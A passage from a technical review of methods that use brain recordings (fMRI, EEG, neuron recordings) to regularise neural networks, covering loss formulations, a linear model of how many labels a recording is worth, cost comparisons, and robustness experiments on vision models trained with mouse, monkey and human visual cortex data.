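$$\mathcal L=\sum_{i\in T}\ell\big(y_i,g(h(x_i))\big)+\lambda\sum_{j\in B}\big\|r_j-W h(x_j)\big\|^2 .$$

$T$ is the set of task samples (stimuli with labels) and $B$ is the set of brain samples (stimuli with recordings). $T$ and $B$ don't have to overlap, so a researcher can combine labelled photographs from one source with recordings from another. The task head $g$ and the brain head $W$ share the features $h$, and $\lambda$ balances the two errors. After training, the researcher discards $W$. Brain-tuning drops the first sum.

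The method relies on features that predict the recording also being useful for the task, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. The network might lower its error mainly by representing the loudness of a voice. A large network can also learn some features that only $W$ uses and others that only $g$ uses. It would then predict the recording well without getting any better at the task.

The network learns the average response, so noise that averages to zero doesn't bias it, but such noise does increase the number of recordings needed.

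### Matching similarity matrices

The units of a network don't correspond one-to-one to neurons or voxels. The third method avoids the problem by comparing stimuli with each other. Let $S^{\text{brain}}_{ij}$ be the similarity between the brain's responses to stimuli $i$ and $j$, for instance the cosine of the angle between them, and let $S^{\text{model}}_{ij}$ be the same quantity for the network's features. The objective is then

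$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{i<j}\left(S^{\text{model}}_{ij}-S^{\text{brain}}_{ij}\right)^2 .$$

If two photographs evoke similar brain activity, the penalty pushes the network to represent them similarly. A variant uses centred kernel alignment, a single score for how well two similarity matrices agree. Both versions assume that the chosen layer should share the overall geometry of the recorded brain region, including distinctions irrelevant to the task.

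The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of images. In one experiment that Mineault and colleagues survey in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, mouse responses to about 5,100 images gave 13 million pairs. But all these pairs come from the same 5,100 responses, and noise distorts every pair. Independent noise makes any two responses look less alike than they are. If the stimulus drives 40% of the variance, as in the simulated scans of Lewis and colleagues, a true cosine similarity of 0.5 is measured as about 0.2. Averaging over more pairs doesn't remove this bias. Mineault and colleagues found in simulations that noise can eliminate the benefit of the penalty, and suggest computing the matrix from a model's predictions of the recordings instead of from the raw data.

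### Reproducing brain-derived features

The fourth method first compresses the recording into a short list of features $z_i$ and then trains one layer of a student network to reproduce them. In *Brain2Model Transfer*, Gallo Aquino, Liu and colleagues (2025) use

$$\mathcal L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{transfer}} .$$

The brain features are a target for a student layer with as many units as there are features, so the method assumes that the compressed features are a good internal code for the task. The student never receives them as input.

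The paper has two versions of the transfer loss. The contrastive version is for cases where people and network get the same stimuli. For each example $i$ in a batch, it is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(S_{ii})}{\sum_j\exp(S_{ij})},\qquad S_{ij}=\frac{z_i\cdot h(x_j)}{\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. The loss is small when the brain features for an example match the student's features for the same example better than its features for the others. The latent version is the mean squared difference between $h(x)$ and $z$, computed on the stimuli that people saw while the task loss uses different ones. Gallo Aquino and colleagues introduced it because an agent that makes its own decisions will soon find itself in situations that no volunteer encountered.

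The researchers tested the contrastive version on a memory game. Six epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes watched a series of images and pressed one button for the current target and another for anything else. The target switched between two images after each correct hit, and a third image was always a distractor. Over 17 sessions, the electrodes recorded 371 neurons, including 202 in the hippocampus and 134 in the cingulate cortex. A program called CEBRA reduced the activity at each moment to seven numbers, because one session had only seven neurons. The student was a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step. The researchers trained it on the 6,800 steps the patients had seen and tested it on 26,000 simulated ones.

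The network reached 96.7% accuracy without brain data and 98.7% with $\alpha=0.02$, which removes about 60% of the errors. The researchers tried ten values of $\alpha$ above zero and chose the one with the highest test accuracy, which biases the result in the method's favor. The difference was clear enough (p < 0.001 over ten random starts) to remain significant after correcting for this selection.

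For the latent version, nine people drove a virtual car through a foggy city while wearing a 64-channel EEG cap. The student was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. It trained on 12,000 images from a different driving simulator. Its code had 64 numbers, one for each EEG channel, and the transfer loss used about 4.6 hours of EEG and video. The reconstruction error fell from 0.080 to 0.071 at $\alpha=0.1$, and seven of the ten values of $\alpha$ gave a significant improvement. The researchers excluded the five of 110 runs in which training diverged.

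As a control, Gallo Aquino and colleagues replaced the brain features with Gaussian noise. The noise did worse than real brain data in both tasks, and worse than no transfer in the memory game. But Gaussian noise differs from brain activity in scale, smoothness over time and correlations between dimensions. They accept that regularisation could still explain part of the gain, and call for tests with permuted recordings.

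The memory game result has another possible explanation. CEBRA's training used the time within each step as a guide, so the seven numbers may largely track how long ago the image appeared. That might help a recurrent network, but a clock would provide the same information. Swapping recordings between steps while keeping the timing intact could test this. *Band2Net* (2026), which uses fMRI to train a decoder of EEG signals, includes a similar control. It swaps fMRI features only between participants in the same experimental condition, which preserves what those participants share and removes only the match between each person's fMRI and EEG.

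### Who calls this privileged information

Some researchers use Vapnik's term "privileged information" for brain data, but mostly for models that still need a brain measurement when in use. *Band2Net* calls fMRI privileged, but its decoder takes EEG as input. *BLEND* (2024) cites Vapnik and Vashist but does the reverse, using neural activity as the ordinary input and behaviour as the privileged information. Sharoni and Sabato cite a study that applies LUPI to diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain images. The closest work is *From the Lab to the Wild* (2023), which uses LUPI to train models of human emotion with signals available only in a laboratory.

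The terms differ for models that work from the stimulus alone. Fong and colleagues use the term "side-stream" data, and Gallo Aquino and colleagues describe transfer learning with the brain as teacher. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) describes brain data as "a form of supervision". *NeuroAI for AI Safety* uses the term "neural data augmentation" in its survey of vision experiments.

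The first version of *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault and colleagues, March 2026) doesn't use the term "privileged information" either. A later version cites work on distillation, but not Vapnik. The link to LUPI is therefore an interpretation of these experiments, and LUPI's theorems apply only where their conditions hold.

### How well recordings fit the definition

All four methods produce a model that takes only the stimulus as input, as LUPI requires. They differ in whether each training stimulus has both a recording and a label, and in whether the recording is used as an input during training.

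| Method | Recording and label for the same stimulus? | Role of the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Example weights (Fong and colleagues) | Yes, for the clear images | Input to an SVM that predicts the label |
| Extra head | Not required | Target |
| Similarity penalty | Not required | Target, as a matrix |
| Brain2Model, memory game | Yes | Target, after compression |
| Brain2Model, driving | No | Target |

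The definition doesn't restrict how the learner uses privileged information, so a recording used as a target still qualifies. In practice, LUPI methods use privileged information as an input. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (2026) describes five methods that came after SVM+, and in each of them part of the training procedure takes $x^*$ as an input, for example to predict the model's loss or the noise in a label.

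A teacher that learns to predict the label from a brain scan can ignore everything in the scan that is irrelevant to the label. A network that has to predict the scan itself has no such filter, and will learn whatever is easiest to predict. However, a teacher needs examples that have both a recording and a label. If the recordings and the labels cover entirely different stimuli, as in the driving experiment, SVM+ and generalised distillation cannot be used, but an extra head still works.

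The number of people recorded also matters. *VisualBackProp for learning using privileged information with CNNs* (2018) gives object outlines as an example of privileged information. Two annotators will draw nearly the same outline, whereas brain responses to the same photograph differ between people. With one volunteer, as in Fong's experiment, the theory can still apply, but only to that person's recordings. With a few volunteers, samples from the same person or session are correlated, which violates the theory's assumption of independence. For estimating an average, the standard correction divides the sample size by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of samples per session and $\rho$ is the share of variance common to a session. With 400 steps per session and $\rho=0.05$, the 6,800 steps of the memory game would be equivalent to about 325 independent steps.

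### Which guarantees survive

However a recording enters the training, it can't make up for information that the stimulus lacks. But this limit applies to the best possible model, which training a large network rarely finds, so a recording might still lead to a better solution when labels are plentiful. The limit also assumes that the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Two networks that do equally well on clean photographs may differ greatly on noisy ones, and training with recordings could produce the better of the two. LUPI theory neither predicts nor rules out this kind of gain, which many of the vision experiments report.

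The faster learning rate does not carry over to methods that use the recording as a target, because its proof depends on a correcting function that takes $x^*$ as input, and these methods have no such function. Fong's method is closer to SVM+ because it is a weighted SVM. But the weights that reproduce an SVM+ solution favour hard examples, as Lapin and colleagues showed, while Fong's weights favour images that are clear from the brain scan. The two sets of weights could match only if the images that are clear from the brain scan were hard for the classifier.

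Feyereisl and Aickelin also point out that SVM+ can reject privileged information that doesn't help. The newer methods lack this safeguard because a fixed $\lambda$ or $\alpha$ makes the network fit the recording whether or not it is useful, which may be why Gaussian noise made the memory network worse. Researchers have to choose both this setting and the brain region by trial and error. *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026) notes that LUPI theory offers no constructive principles for designing good privileged information.

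One guarantee applies when the privileged information is a target. In *Using Time-Series Privileged Information for Provably Efficient Learning of Prediction Models*, Karlsson and Willbo (2021) consider measurements made between the input and the outcome. The learner predicts each stage from the one before and chains the predictions. They prove that this needs less data than predicting the outcome directly if the system is linear with Gaussian noise.

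Brain activity comes between a stimulus and a person's response, so the result might apply when the label is that response, such as a patient's button press. But the recording would have to capture everything through which the stimulus affects the response, and a recording of a few hundred neurons can't do that. The result fits a speech model's transcripts even less well, because the correct transcript depends on the audio, not on the listener's brain activity.

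## How many labelled examples a brain recording is worth

Methods that use a recording as a target have no general guarantee, but Lewis and colleagues calculate the gain from one such method, measured in extra labels, in a simplified setting where the brain and the task are both linear.

### A linear model of the brain and the task

The model has four parts: a stimulus $x$, the brain's internal ("latent") features $\ell$, the recording $r$, and the task target $y$. Three equations connect them:

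$$\ell=A^\top x+\eta_\ell,\qquad r=H^\top \ell+\eta_r,\qquad y=\beta^\top x+\eta_y .$$

The stimulus is a list of $d_x$ numbers, such as the pixels of an image, which vary independently with variance 1. The matrix $A$ reduces it to a shorter list of $d_\ell$ latent features, and $H$ mixes those features into voxels. The target is a sum of the stimulus values weighted by $\beta$. The $\eta$ terms are Gaussian and represent the brain's own variability, the scanner's measurement error, and the label noise, which has variance $\sigma_y^2$.

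To roughly imitate visual fMRI, Lewis and colleagues use 64-by-64-pixel images ($d_x=4096$), 410 latent features and 10,000 voxels that each sum four features. The features respond to 410 independent combinations of pixels, or "directions" in the space of images. Changing an image along any of the other 3,686 directions leaves the recording the same, apart from noise.

The target depends on the image, not the brain, so recordings can help only if the directions that matter for the task are mostly among the 410 that the recorded features depend on. The task-brain mismatch $m$ is the length of the part of the task weights $\beta$ that lies outside those 410 directions. For example, if a stimulus is described by just three numbers, the recorded features depend on the first two, and the task weights are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.05, then $m=0.05$.

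In the fMRI simulations, $\beta$ has length 1, so $m^2$ is the share of the task signal that the recorded features miss. The main simulations use $m=0.05$, so the features miss only 0.25% of it. This is a demanding condition, because $m$ also covers whatever the scanner fails to pick up. If a group of neurons represents a feature but the voxels average it away, that feature counts towards $m$ as if the brain did not represent it.

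### Learning what to ignore

The learner has $n_B$ brain samples and $n_T$ task samples. It first fits an encoding model with a bottleneck,

$$\min_{A,H}\ \frac{1}{n_B}\,\|R-XAH\|^2 ,$$

where the rows of $X$ and $R$ are the stimuli and their recordings. All 10,000 voxel predictions have to pass through 410 features. The learner keeps only the estimate $\hat A$, which describes the set of directions that the voxels respond to, known as a subspace.

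It then learns the task from the labelled examples:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{n_T}\,\|y-X\beta\|^2+\lambda\,\|(I-P_{\hat A})\beta\|^2 .$$

The matrix $P_{\hat A}$ projects $\beta$ onto the learned subspace, so the penalty applies only to the task weights outside it. A very large $\lambda$ forces those weights to zero. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary least squares, which does not use the recordings and is the comparison method throughout the paper.

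### The exchange rate

Let $\varepsilon(n_B,n_T)$ be the error on new examples. The exchange rate $\rho$ is the number that satisfies

$$\varepsilon(n_B,n_T)=\varepsilon(0,\ n_T+\rho\,n_B).$$

If training with 10,000 brain samples and 50,000 labels produces the same error as training with 70,000 labels alone, the brain samples replace 20,000 labels, or 29% of the 70,000. Each brain sample is then worth two labels on average, so $\rho=2$.

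The formula for $\rho$ follows from a trade-off in the choice of $\lambda$. With $n_T$ labels, least squares has an error of about $\sigma_y^2 d_x/n_T$ on top of the unavoidable label noise, because noise disturbs all $d_x$ weights. A small penalty shrinks the weights outside the subspace by a fraction of about $\lambda$. This removes about $2\lambda\sigma_y^2(d_x-d_\ell)/n_T$ of the error, but it also shrinks the part of the true $\beta$ that lies outside, which adds $\lambda^2\gamma$. Here $\gamma$ is the squared mismatch with the learned subspace:

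$$\gamma=m^2+\frac{(d_x-d_\ell)\,\delta}{n_B}.$$

The second term is there because a finite number of recordings locates the subspace imperfectly, and $\delta$ measures how hard it is to locate. The best penalty is $\lambda=\sigma_y^2(d_x-d_\ell)/(\gamma n_T)$, and it reduces the error by $\sigma_y^4(d_x-d_\ell)^2/(\gamma n_T^2)$. Adding $v$ labels to plain least squares would reduce the error by about $v\,\sigma_y^2d_x/n_T^2$. Setting the two reductions equal and dividing $v$ by $n_B$ gives

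$$\rho=\frac{d_x-d_\ell}{d_x}\cdot\frac{\sigma_y^2}{\dfrac{n_B\,m^2}{d_x-d_\ell}+\delta}.$$

This holds when both kinds of sample are plentiful. Brain recordings help the learner as much as a fixed number of extra labels would. The error shrinks as $1/n_T$ with or without recordings, so they don't bring the faster learning rate that Vapnik's theory predicts under special conditions.

The first factor is the share of directions that the penalty can act on, here 90%. The label noise $\sigma_y^2$ is in the numerator because each label is worth less when labels are noisier, so a recording replaces more of them. The term with $n_B$ makes each additional brain sample worth less than the one before, and this decline is faster when the mismatch is larger.

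If every latent feature has the same effective noise $s$, then $\delta=s\left(\|\beta_A\|^2-m^2d_\ell/(d_x-d_\ell)\right)$, where $\beta_A$ is the part of $\beta$ inside the brain's subspace. In the simulated fMRI, the brain's own variability contributes 0.5 to $s$. The scanner adds only about 0.04, because each feature reaches about 98 voxels and their measurement errors largely average out, so $\delta$ is about 0.54. $\delta$ is negative if the recorded features capture less of the task than randomly chosen directions would. More recordings then lower the learner's performance, because they direct it more precisely to the wrong features.

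The table shows what the formula gives for these settings with $m=0.05$, one image every two seconds, and $\sigma_y^2$ set to 1 for illustration.

| Scanning time | Brain samples | Labels per brain sample ($\rho$) | Total value in labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 18,000 | 1.6 | 29,000 |
| 100 hours | 180,000 | 1.4 | 245,000 |
| 1,000 hours | 1.8 million | 0.5 | 920,000 |
| 10,000 hours | 18 million | 0.07 | 1.27 million |

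### The ceiling

The total value levels off because even unlimited recordings can't reveal the part of the task that the recorded features miss. As both kinds of sample grow without limit, the value approaches

$$v_\infty=\frac{\sigma_y^2\,(d_x-d_\ell)^2}{d_x\,m^2}=\frac{1\times 3686^2}{4096\times 0.05^2}\approx 1.33\text{ million labels}.$$

Since $m$ is squared, doubling it to 0.1 cuts the ceiling to a quarter, about 332,000.

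Comparing two ways of handling the weights outside the brain's subspace shows where a number of this size comes from. A learner that knows the subspace exactly and sets those weights to zero has an error of $m^2=0.0025$ from the missing part of the task, however many labels it has. Least squares estimates the 3,686 weights with a combined error of $3686/n_T$, which drops below 0.0025 once there are more than about 1.47 million labels. Above that number, estimating the weights is more accurate than setting them to zero.

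A fixed amount of recording saves a smaller share of the labels as the number of labels grows. With 1,000 hours of scans and the settings in the table, the paper's error formula implies that recordings save about 82% of the labels when the learner has 100,000 labels, 45% at 1 million, 8% at 10 million and under 1% at 100 million. The saving cannot exceed 90%, because the learner must still learn the weights on the 410 recorded features from labels.

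These figures assume that the researcher reduces $\lambda$ as labels accumulate. Lewis and colleagues show that a strong fixed penalty helps when labels are few but leaves an error that more labels can't remove, and eventually the learner does worse than one trained without recordings. A laboratory that tunes the penalty on a small labelled set and keeps it for a large one could therefore get worse results than if it had not used the recordings.

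### Why the value comes from what the brain ignores

Lewis and colleagues found that, surprisingly, brain data helps most with the features that the brain doesn't represent. They divided the test inputs into the part that the recorded brain activity responds to and the part that it doesn't. With unlimited samples, brain data has no value for the first part, and its value for the second part alone is $v_\infty\,d_x/(d_x-d_\ell)$, or 1.47 million labels in the example above.

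This is because the penalty applies only outside the brain's subspace. Inside it, the learner estimates the weights from the labels, just as it would without recordings. A scan can show that visual cortex responds to vertical edges, but not whether a vertical edge counts for or against the label "building". Outside the subspace, the recordings indicate that the directions probably don't matter, so any apparent connection with the label is probably noise. With a finite number of recordings, a little value remains inside the subspace, but after 1,000 hours of scanning it is worth only one or two thousand labels, compared with 920,000 overall.

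In the linear model, a successful experiment of this kind would mean that the recordings transferred an invariance, which is a tendency to give the same output when an irrelevant property of the input changes, but not the rule for using the relevant properties. This conclusion follows partly from the method's design, since the penalty acts only outside the subspace and the target doesn't depend on brain activity. A network trained to reproduce nonlinear brain features might also gain something inside the subspace.

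### When the test inputs change

An invariance is most useful when the irrelevant properties vary more in use than in training. Lewis and colleagues test this by shifting the variance of the test inputs from the directions the brain responds to towards those it ignores, while keeping the penalty that was best for the original inputs. The share of labels saved rises as more of the variance falls in the ignored directions. If the test inputs vary only in the directions the brain responds to, the saving nearly disappears.

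This may explain why, in some experiments, vision models trained with recordings show small gains on clean photographs and larger ones on corrupted photographs. The explanation would apply only if the corruption mainly changes things that the recorded neurons don't respond to. If blur alters the features that visual cortex uses, the linear model predicts no special protection against it.

Brain data can also do harm. Let $s$ be the variance of the test inputs along the missed part of the task (the direction of $\beta$ outside the brain's subspace) and let $\bar s$ be their average variance over all ignored directions. If the total variance stays the same, the value with plentiful samples is

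$$v_\infty\,(2\bar s-s).$$

For the original inputs, both variances are 1 and the value is $v_\infty$, or 1.33 million labels. If the variance along the missed direction triples, the average over 3,686 directions hardly changes, and the value becomes $v_\infty(2-3)=-v_\infty$. Using the recordings is then equivalent to losing 1.33 million labels.

Suppose a network has to recognise dog breeds, and the task depends slightly on fine fur texture, which the voxels don't capture. The penalty weakens the network's use of texture. On ordinary photographs this does little harm and suppresses a lot of noise, but on a test set of breeds that differ mainly in their fur, the network has lost part of the feature it needs. An adversary could also choose inputs that vary in precisely this texture.

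The harm occurs only if the researcher keeps the old penalty. With labelled examples from the new test set, the researcher could choose $\lambda$ again, and the same error formula would then give the recording a positive value of $v_\infty\,\bar s^2/s$, or about 440,000 labels when the variance triples. But the researcher would have to know about the change in advance. Using the recording to decide which features to ignore is safe only when the features missing from it remain unimportant for the task and test conditions.

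### When recordings are worth buying

Let $c_B$ be the cost of a brain sample and $c_T$ the cost of a label. Lewis and colleagues show that a laboratory with a large budget should spend part of it on recordings only if $\delta$ is positive and

$$F=\frac{c_T}{c_B}\cdot\frac{d_x-d_\ell}{d_x}\cdot\frac{\sigma_y^2}{\delta}>1 .$$

The last two factors are the exchange rate of the earliest brain samples, before diminishing returns set in. The condition therefore means that these samples must be worth more labels than the same money would buy. The mismatch $m$ hardly affects whether to buy any recordings, but it has a large effect on how many. The best number is

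$$n_B=\frac{(d_x-d_\ell)\,\delta}{m^2}\left(\sqrt F-1\right),$$

according to the proof in the paper's appendix. (The version in the main text has $\sqrt F-\delta$ in place of $\delta(\sqrt F-1)$, which appears to be a slip.) This number doesn't grow with the budget, so even a very rich laboratory should stop buying scans at some point and spend the rest on labels.

In the paper's fMRI example, the laboratory should buy no brain data once a brain sample costs 20 times as much as a label. Its labels are much noisier than those in the illustration above, with $\sigma_y^2$ of about 15. With that value, $F$ gives a break-even ratio of about 25, close to the example's 20. The exact ratio depends on how the simulated voxels pool the latent features. If a brain sample cost only five times as much as a label, the laboratory would do best to buy about 980,000 samples, or 545 hours of scanning. After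 paying for them, it would be as well off as if it had received about 6 million extra labels.

Real fMRI costs much more than that. In *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity*, Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues (2025) used published prices to estimate hourly costs of \$263 for EEG, \$550 for MEG, \$935 for fMRI with a standard 3-tesla magnet and \$1,093 with a 7-tesla magnet. If a person labels images for \$15 an hour, and the labeller and the scanner each get through one image every two seconds, an fMRI sample costs 62 to 73 times as much as a label, more than three times the cut-off. A thousand hours in the 3-tesla scanner would cost \$935,000, enough to buy about 112 million labels. The recordings would be worth about 14 million labels, even with the noisy labels of the paper's example.

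This comparison depends on how long each label and each scan takes. If a labeller takes ten seconds per label, the ratio for the cheaper scanner falls to about 12 and fMRI becomes worth buying in the simulated example. If each scan takes ten seconds instead, as in one of the fMRI datasets that Banville and colleagues analysed, the ratio rises to about 310.

The break-even ratio depends on how much information a brain sample contains as well as on its price. In one of the EEG datasets, volunteers saw ten images a second, which at \$263 an hour makes a brain sample slightly cheaper than a label. But a single EEG response contains much less information than an fMRI response. Banville and colleagues trained networks to work out from brain activity which image a person was viewing, and estimated that reaching the same low accuracy would take 57 trials with 7-tesla fMRI, about 2,300 with MEG and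 about 5,000 with EEG. The value of $\delta$ would therefore be much larger for EEG than for fMRI.

Better scanners would barely change the result in the simulation. Measurement error accounts for only 0.04 of the 0.54 in $\delta$, so a perfect instrument that recorded the same features would raise the break-even ratio from about 25 to 27. The remaining noise is the brain's own variability, which no instrument can remove. Measurement error is independent across voxels in the model, but in real scans head movement disturbs many voxels at once, so real scanners have more room for improvement. A better instrument might also record features that fMRI misses, which would reduce $m$.

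The case for brain recordings is stronger when labels are expensive for other reasons. A specialist's judgement may cost several dollars, and at that price scanning a volunteer is cheaper. However, an untrained volunteer's brain may not represent the features that the specialist relies on, and scanning the specialist means paying for their time too. The cost condition doesn't apply to recordings that already exist, so a public dataset only needs to have positive value.

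### Favourable settings and a weak baseline

Lewis and colleagues state that they chose settings that favour brain recordings. These include the small mismatch and the high label noise. With $\sigma_y^2=15$, only about 6% of the variation in the labels reflects the stimulus, compared with 40% of the variation in a voxel. People who name the main object in a photograph agree far more often than that would suggest, although in a linear model any variation in the labels that a linear function can't explain also counts as noise. If $\sigma_y^2$ were 1, the break-even cost ratio would drop from about 25 to 1.7. At one image every two seconds, a label would then have to cost about 31 cents for a 3-tesla scan to be worth buying.

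The main simulations also assume an optimistic amount of data, 1,000 hours of fMRI. The benchmark assembled by Banville and colleagues, which they describe as the largest of its kind, had 498 hours from 84 people, including the EEG and MEG. The model also treats all brain samples as if they came from one brain. In the benchmark, adding more volunteers usually improved decoding only slightly and sometimes made it worse. Doubling the number of people in an EEG dataset from 24 to 48 raised the correlation by 0.004, which was not statistically significant. A thousand hours (1.8 million samples) pooled from many people would therefore probably be worth less than the formula gives.

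The choice of baseline matters most when the mismatch is large. Least squares has no regularisation, so almost any sensible penalty improves on it. In the model, even recordings unrelated to the task ($m=1$) are worth about 3,300 labels when $\sigma_y^2=1$, because shrinking thousands of poorly estimated weights reduces noise even when the choice of weights is uninformed. Ridge regression shrinks all the weights equally and needs no recordings. When $d_\ell=0$ and $m=1$, the ceiling formula describes ridge regression and gives 4,096 labels, more than the irrelevant recordings are worth.

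| Share of the task signal that the recorded features miss | Maximum value in labels ($\sigma_y^2=1$) |
|---|---|
| 0.25% ($m=0.05$) | 1,330,000 |
| 1% ($m=0.1$) | 332,000 |
| 10% | 33,000 |
| 50% | 6,600 |
| 90% (as with randomly chosen directions) | 3,700 |
| 100% | 3,300 |
| Ridge regression, no recordings | 4,100 |

The row for randomly chosen directions shows what a permuted control would produce in this model, since shuffled recordings point to a random subspace. If the recordings miss half of the task signal, knowing the brain's subspace perfectly is worth only about 2,500 more labels than ridge regression, which needs no recordings.

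The learner also has to know the number of latent features in advance. Guessing 820 features instead of 410 would add random directions and lower the ceiling by only about 11%. Guessing too low can do more harm, because the learner then penalizes a feature the task needs. If the task depends equally on all 410 features, leaving out just one nearly doubles $m^2$ and cuts the ceiling almost in half. Researchers take this risk when they compress recordings to a few numbers before training.

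Lewis and colleagues checked their formulas by simulation, but only in a tiny system with 8 inputs, 5 latent features and 8 recording channels, because simulating the full-size system wasn't feasible. The results agreed closely with the theory, even with moderate numbers of labels. This confirms the algebra but doesn't test whether brains or tasks resemble the model.

The linear simulation could underestimate or overestimate how many labels recordings save. A deep network has to learn nonlinear features, such as the outline of a face, and may need a great many labels to do it. If recordings could help the network find such features, they might save more labels than a linear model can show, because a linear model only estimates weights for features it is given. But the simulated learner starts with no knowledge of images, while a pretrained network has already learned from unlabelled data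 which variations in its input rarely matter. For a pretrained network, recordings are worth only what they add to that knowledge, which fits the smaller gain that Fong and colleagues found when they used AlexNet's features.

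## Vision models regularised with neural recordings

Researchers have trained vision models on recordings from mice, monkeys and people, mostly in the hope of making them more robust. A robust network still recognises a picture after someone has altered it without changing what it shows. The alteration may be a common corruption, such as graininess, blur, fog or heavy compression. It may also be an adversarial attack, which searches for the small change that harms the network most. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the attack looks for the perturbation

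$$\tau=\underset{\|\tau\|\le\epsilon}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \ell\big(y,f(x+\tau)\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ limits its size. Under the most common limit, written $L_\infty$, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. Digital brightness runs from 0 to 255, so $\epsilon=3/255$ allows a change of three levels per pixel, which people can hardly see. Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, show a photograph of a llama that a network labels a Komodo lizard, with 99.6% confidence, after an attack of about 4/255. People aren't fooled by such changes, which is why their visual system looks like a promising teacher.

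### Mouse visual cortex

In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) showed 5,100 greyscale photographs, for half a second each, to mice whose heads were fixed but who could run on a treadmill. The researchers used two-photon imaging to record about 8,000 neurons at a time in primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. They used these responses as the target of a similarity penalty.

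Noise was the main obstacle. The mice saw 5,000 of the photographs only once and the other 100 ten times. For those 100, similarities calculated from single showings correlated at only 0.39 with the averages over repeated showings. Some of the variation wasn't visual, because activity in V1 also changes when a mouse runs or moves its eyes.

Li and colleagues therefore trained a small convolutional network to predict each neuron's response from the photograph, the position and size of the pupil, and the running speed. They then calculated the similarities from its predictions, and the correlation with the repeated showings rose to 0.73. The predictions are the same every time for the same picture, and the effects of running and eye movement can be separated out. When they used the raw similarities, they didn't get the same improvement in robustness.

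Denoising also means that the final network learns from a small network's predictions of the mouse neurons' responses instead of the recorded responses. It can't pick up anything in the recordings that the small network failed to predict, and some of the benefit could come from the small network's own biases rather than the mouse data.

The final network was ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, which learned to classify greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. For each pair of the mouse photographs, training added a multiple of

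$$\big[\operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{CNN}}_{ij})-\operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{neural}}_{ij})\big]^2 .$$

The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1, so a similarity of 0.9 where the target is 0.8 is penalised about 14 times as much as a similarity of 0.1 where the target is 0. Training also determined which of five layers was matched to the mouse recordings, usually an early one.

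With the strongest random noise added to the test pictures, the mouse-trained network classified about 50% of them correctly, compared with about 20% for an ordinary ResNet18. It did slightly worse on clean pictures. Li and colleagues also measured the smallest adversarial perturbation that changed the network's classification, and took the median over 1,000 pictures. The second column below uses $L_2$, which limits the overall size of the perturbation instead of the change to any one pixel.

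| Target of the similarity penalty | Smallest successful attack, $L_\infty$ | Smallest successful attack, $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Features of VGG19, another vision network | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities, shuffled | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities, denoised | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The mouse similarities did best on both measures, but the shuffled ones produced about half of the improvement, so only the other half can come from what the mouse neurons represent. The VGG19 row shows that this existing network couldn't replace the recordings. But VGG19 is an ordinary, fragile network, so a harder test would use the features of a network that already resists attacks.

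### Monkey and human visual cortex

Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, used an extra head instead of a similarity penalty. They recorded 458 V1 neurons in two awake macaques that looked at about 24,000 greyscale photographs, each for 120 milliseconds. They too trained a predictive model first, and then used it to generate responses to all 100,000 training pictures in Tiny ImageNet, a 200-category collection, most of which no monkey had seen. A version of VGG19 learned to classify these pictures and, from one of its early layers, to predict the generated responses. Its loss was

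$$\frac{1}{\sigma_c^2}\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\frac{1}{2\sigma_n^2}\mathcal L_{\text{neural}}+\log\sigma_c+\log\sigma_n .$$

Training adjusts $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_n$ along with the network. If the neural error stays high, $\sigma_n$ grows and the neural term gets less weight. The logarithm stops $\sigma_n$ from growing without limit. This learned weighting replaces the fixed $\lambda$ of simpler methods, but it doesn't check whether the recordings help with classification.

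Safarani and colleagues also tested whether this kind of training can transfer robustness. They trained the lower layers of one network on corrupted pictures, used that network to generate artificial "neural" responses to clean pictures, and trained a new network on those responses. In most cases, the new network was nearly as robust as the first, even though it had never seen a corrupted picture.

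The monkey data had a smaller effect. The network trained on it beat the ordinary one on 9 of 14 corruptions, mostly noise, blur and digital artefacts such as compression. It did no better on weather corruptions such as snow and fog. Training on shuffled responses brought no benefit. Among networks trained with different mixtures of the two tasks, those that predicted V1 better were also more robust, even after allowing for their accuracy on clean pictures.

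V1 is the start of the ventral stream, the series of regions through which the brain recognises objects. In 2022 Dapello and colleagues fitted a network to recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex, at the other end of the stream, and reported better resistance to attacks. Shao and colleagues (2024) compared seven regions along the human ventral stream, using fMRI from the Natural Scenes Dataset. For each region they trained a predictive model and used its outputs to guide a ResNet18 as it learned to classify photographs from the large ImageNet collection.

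Networks guided by regions later in the visual stream were more robust. Guidance from V1 and V2 helped least, V4 helped more, three later regions helped more still, and the temporal-occipital region (TO) helped most. The order was the same under five kinds of attack. It also held on smaller images, although the gains shrank, and when the researchers reused the networks' features to write captions. The order is hard to explain as generic regularisation, since all seven networks went through the same procedure. However, models can predict some regions' activity better than others', which might affect how strongly each region constrains the network.

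The guided networks also relied more on shape. Given a picture with the outline of a llama and the texture of broccoli, an ordinary network tends to answer "broccoli", and guidance from later regions moved the answers towards "llama". By penalising large weights, Shao and colleagues made other networks comparably smooth, meaning that small changes to the picture had little effect on their error. Those networks did not become as shape-based, which suggests that smoothness alone doesn't explain the effect of the recordings. One weakness of the main robustness results is that they show accuracy under attack as a share of each network's accuracy on clean pictures, so they don't show any accuracy lost on clean pictures.

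### Shuffled recordings and matched noise

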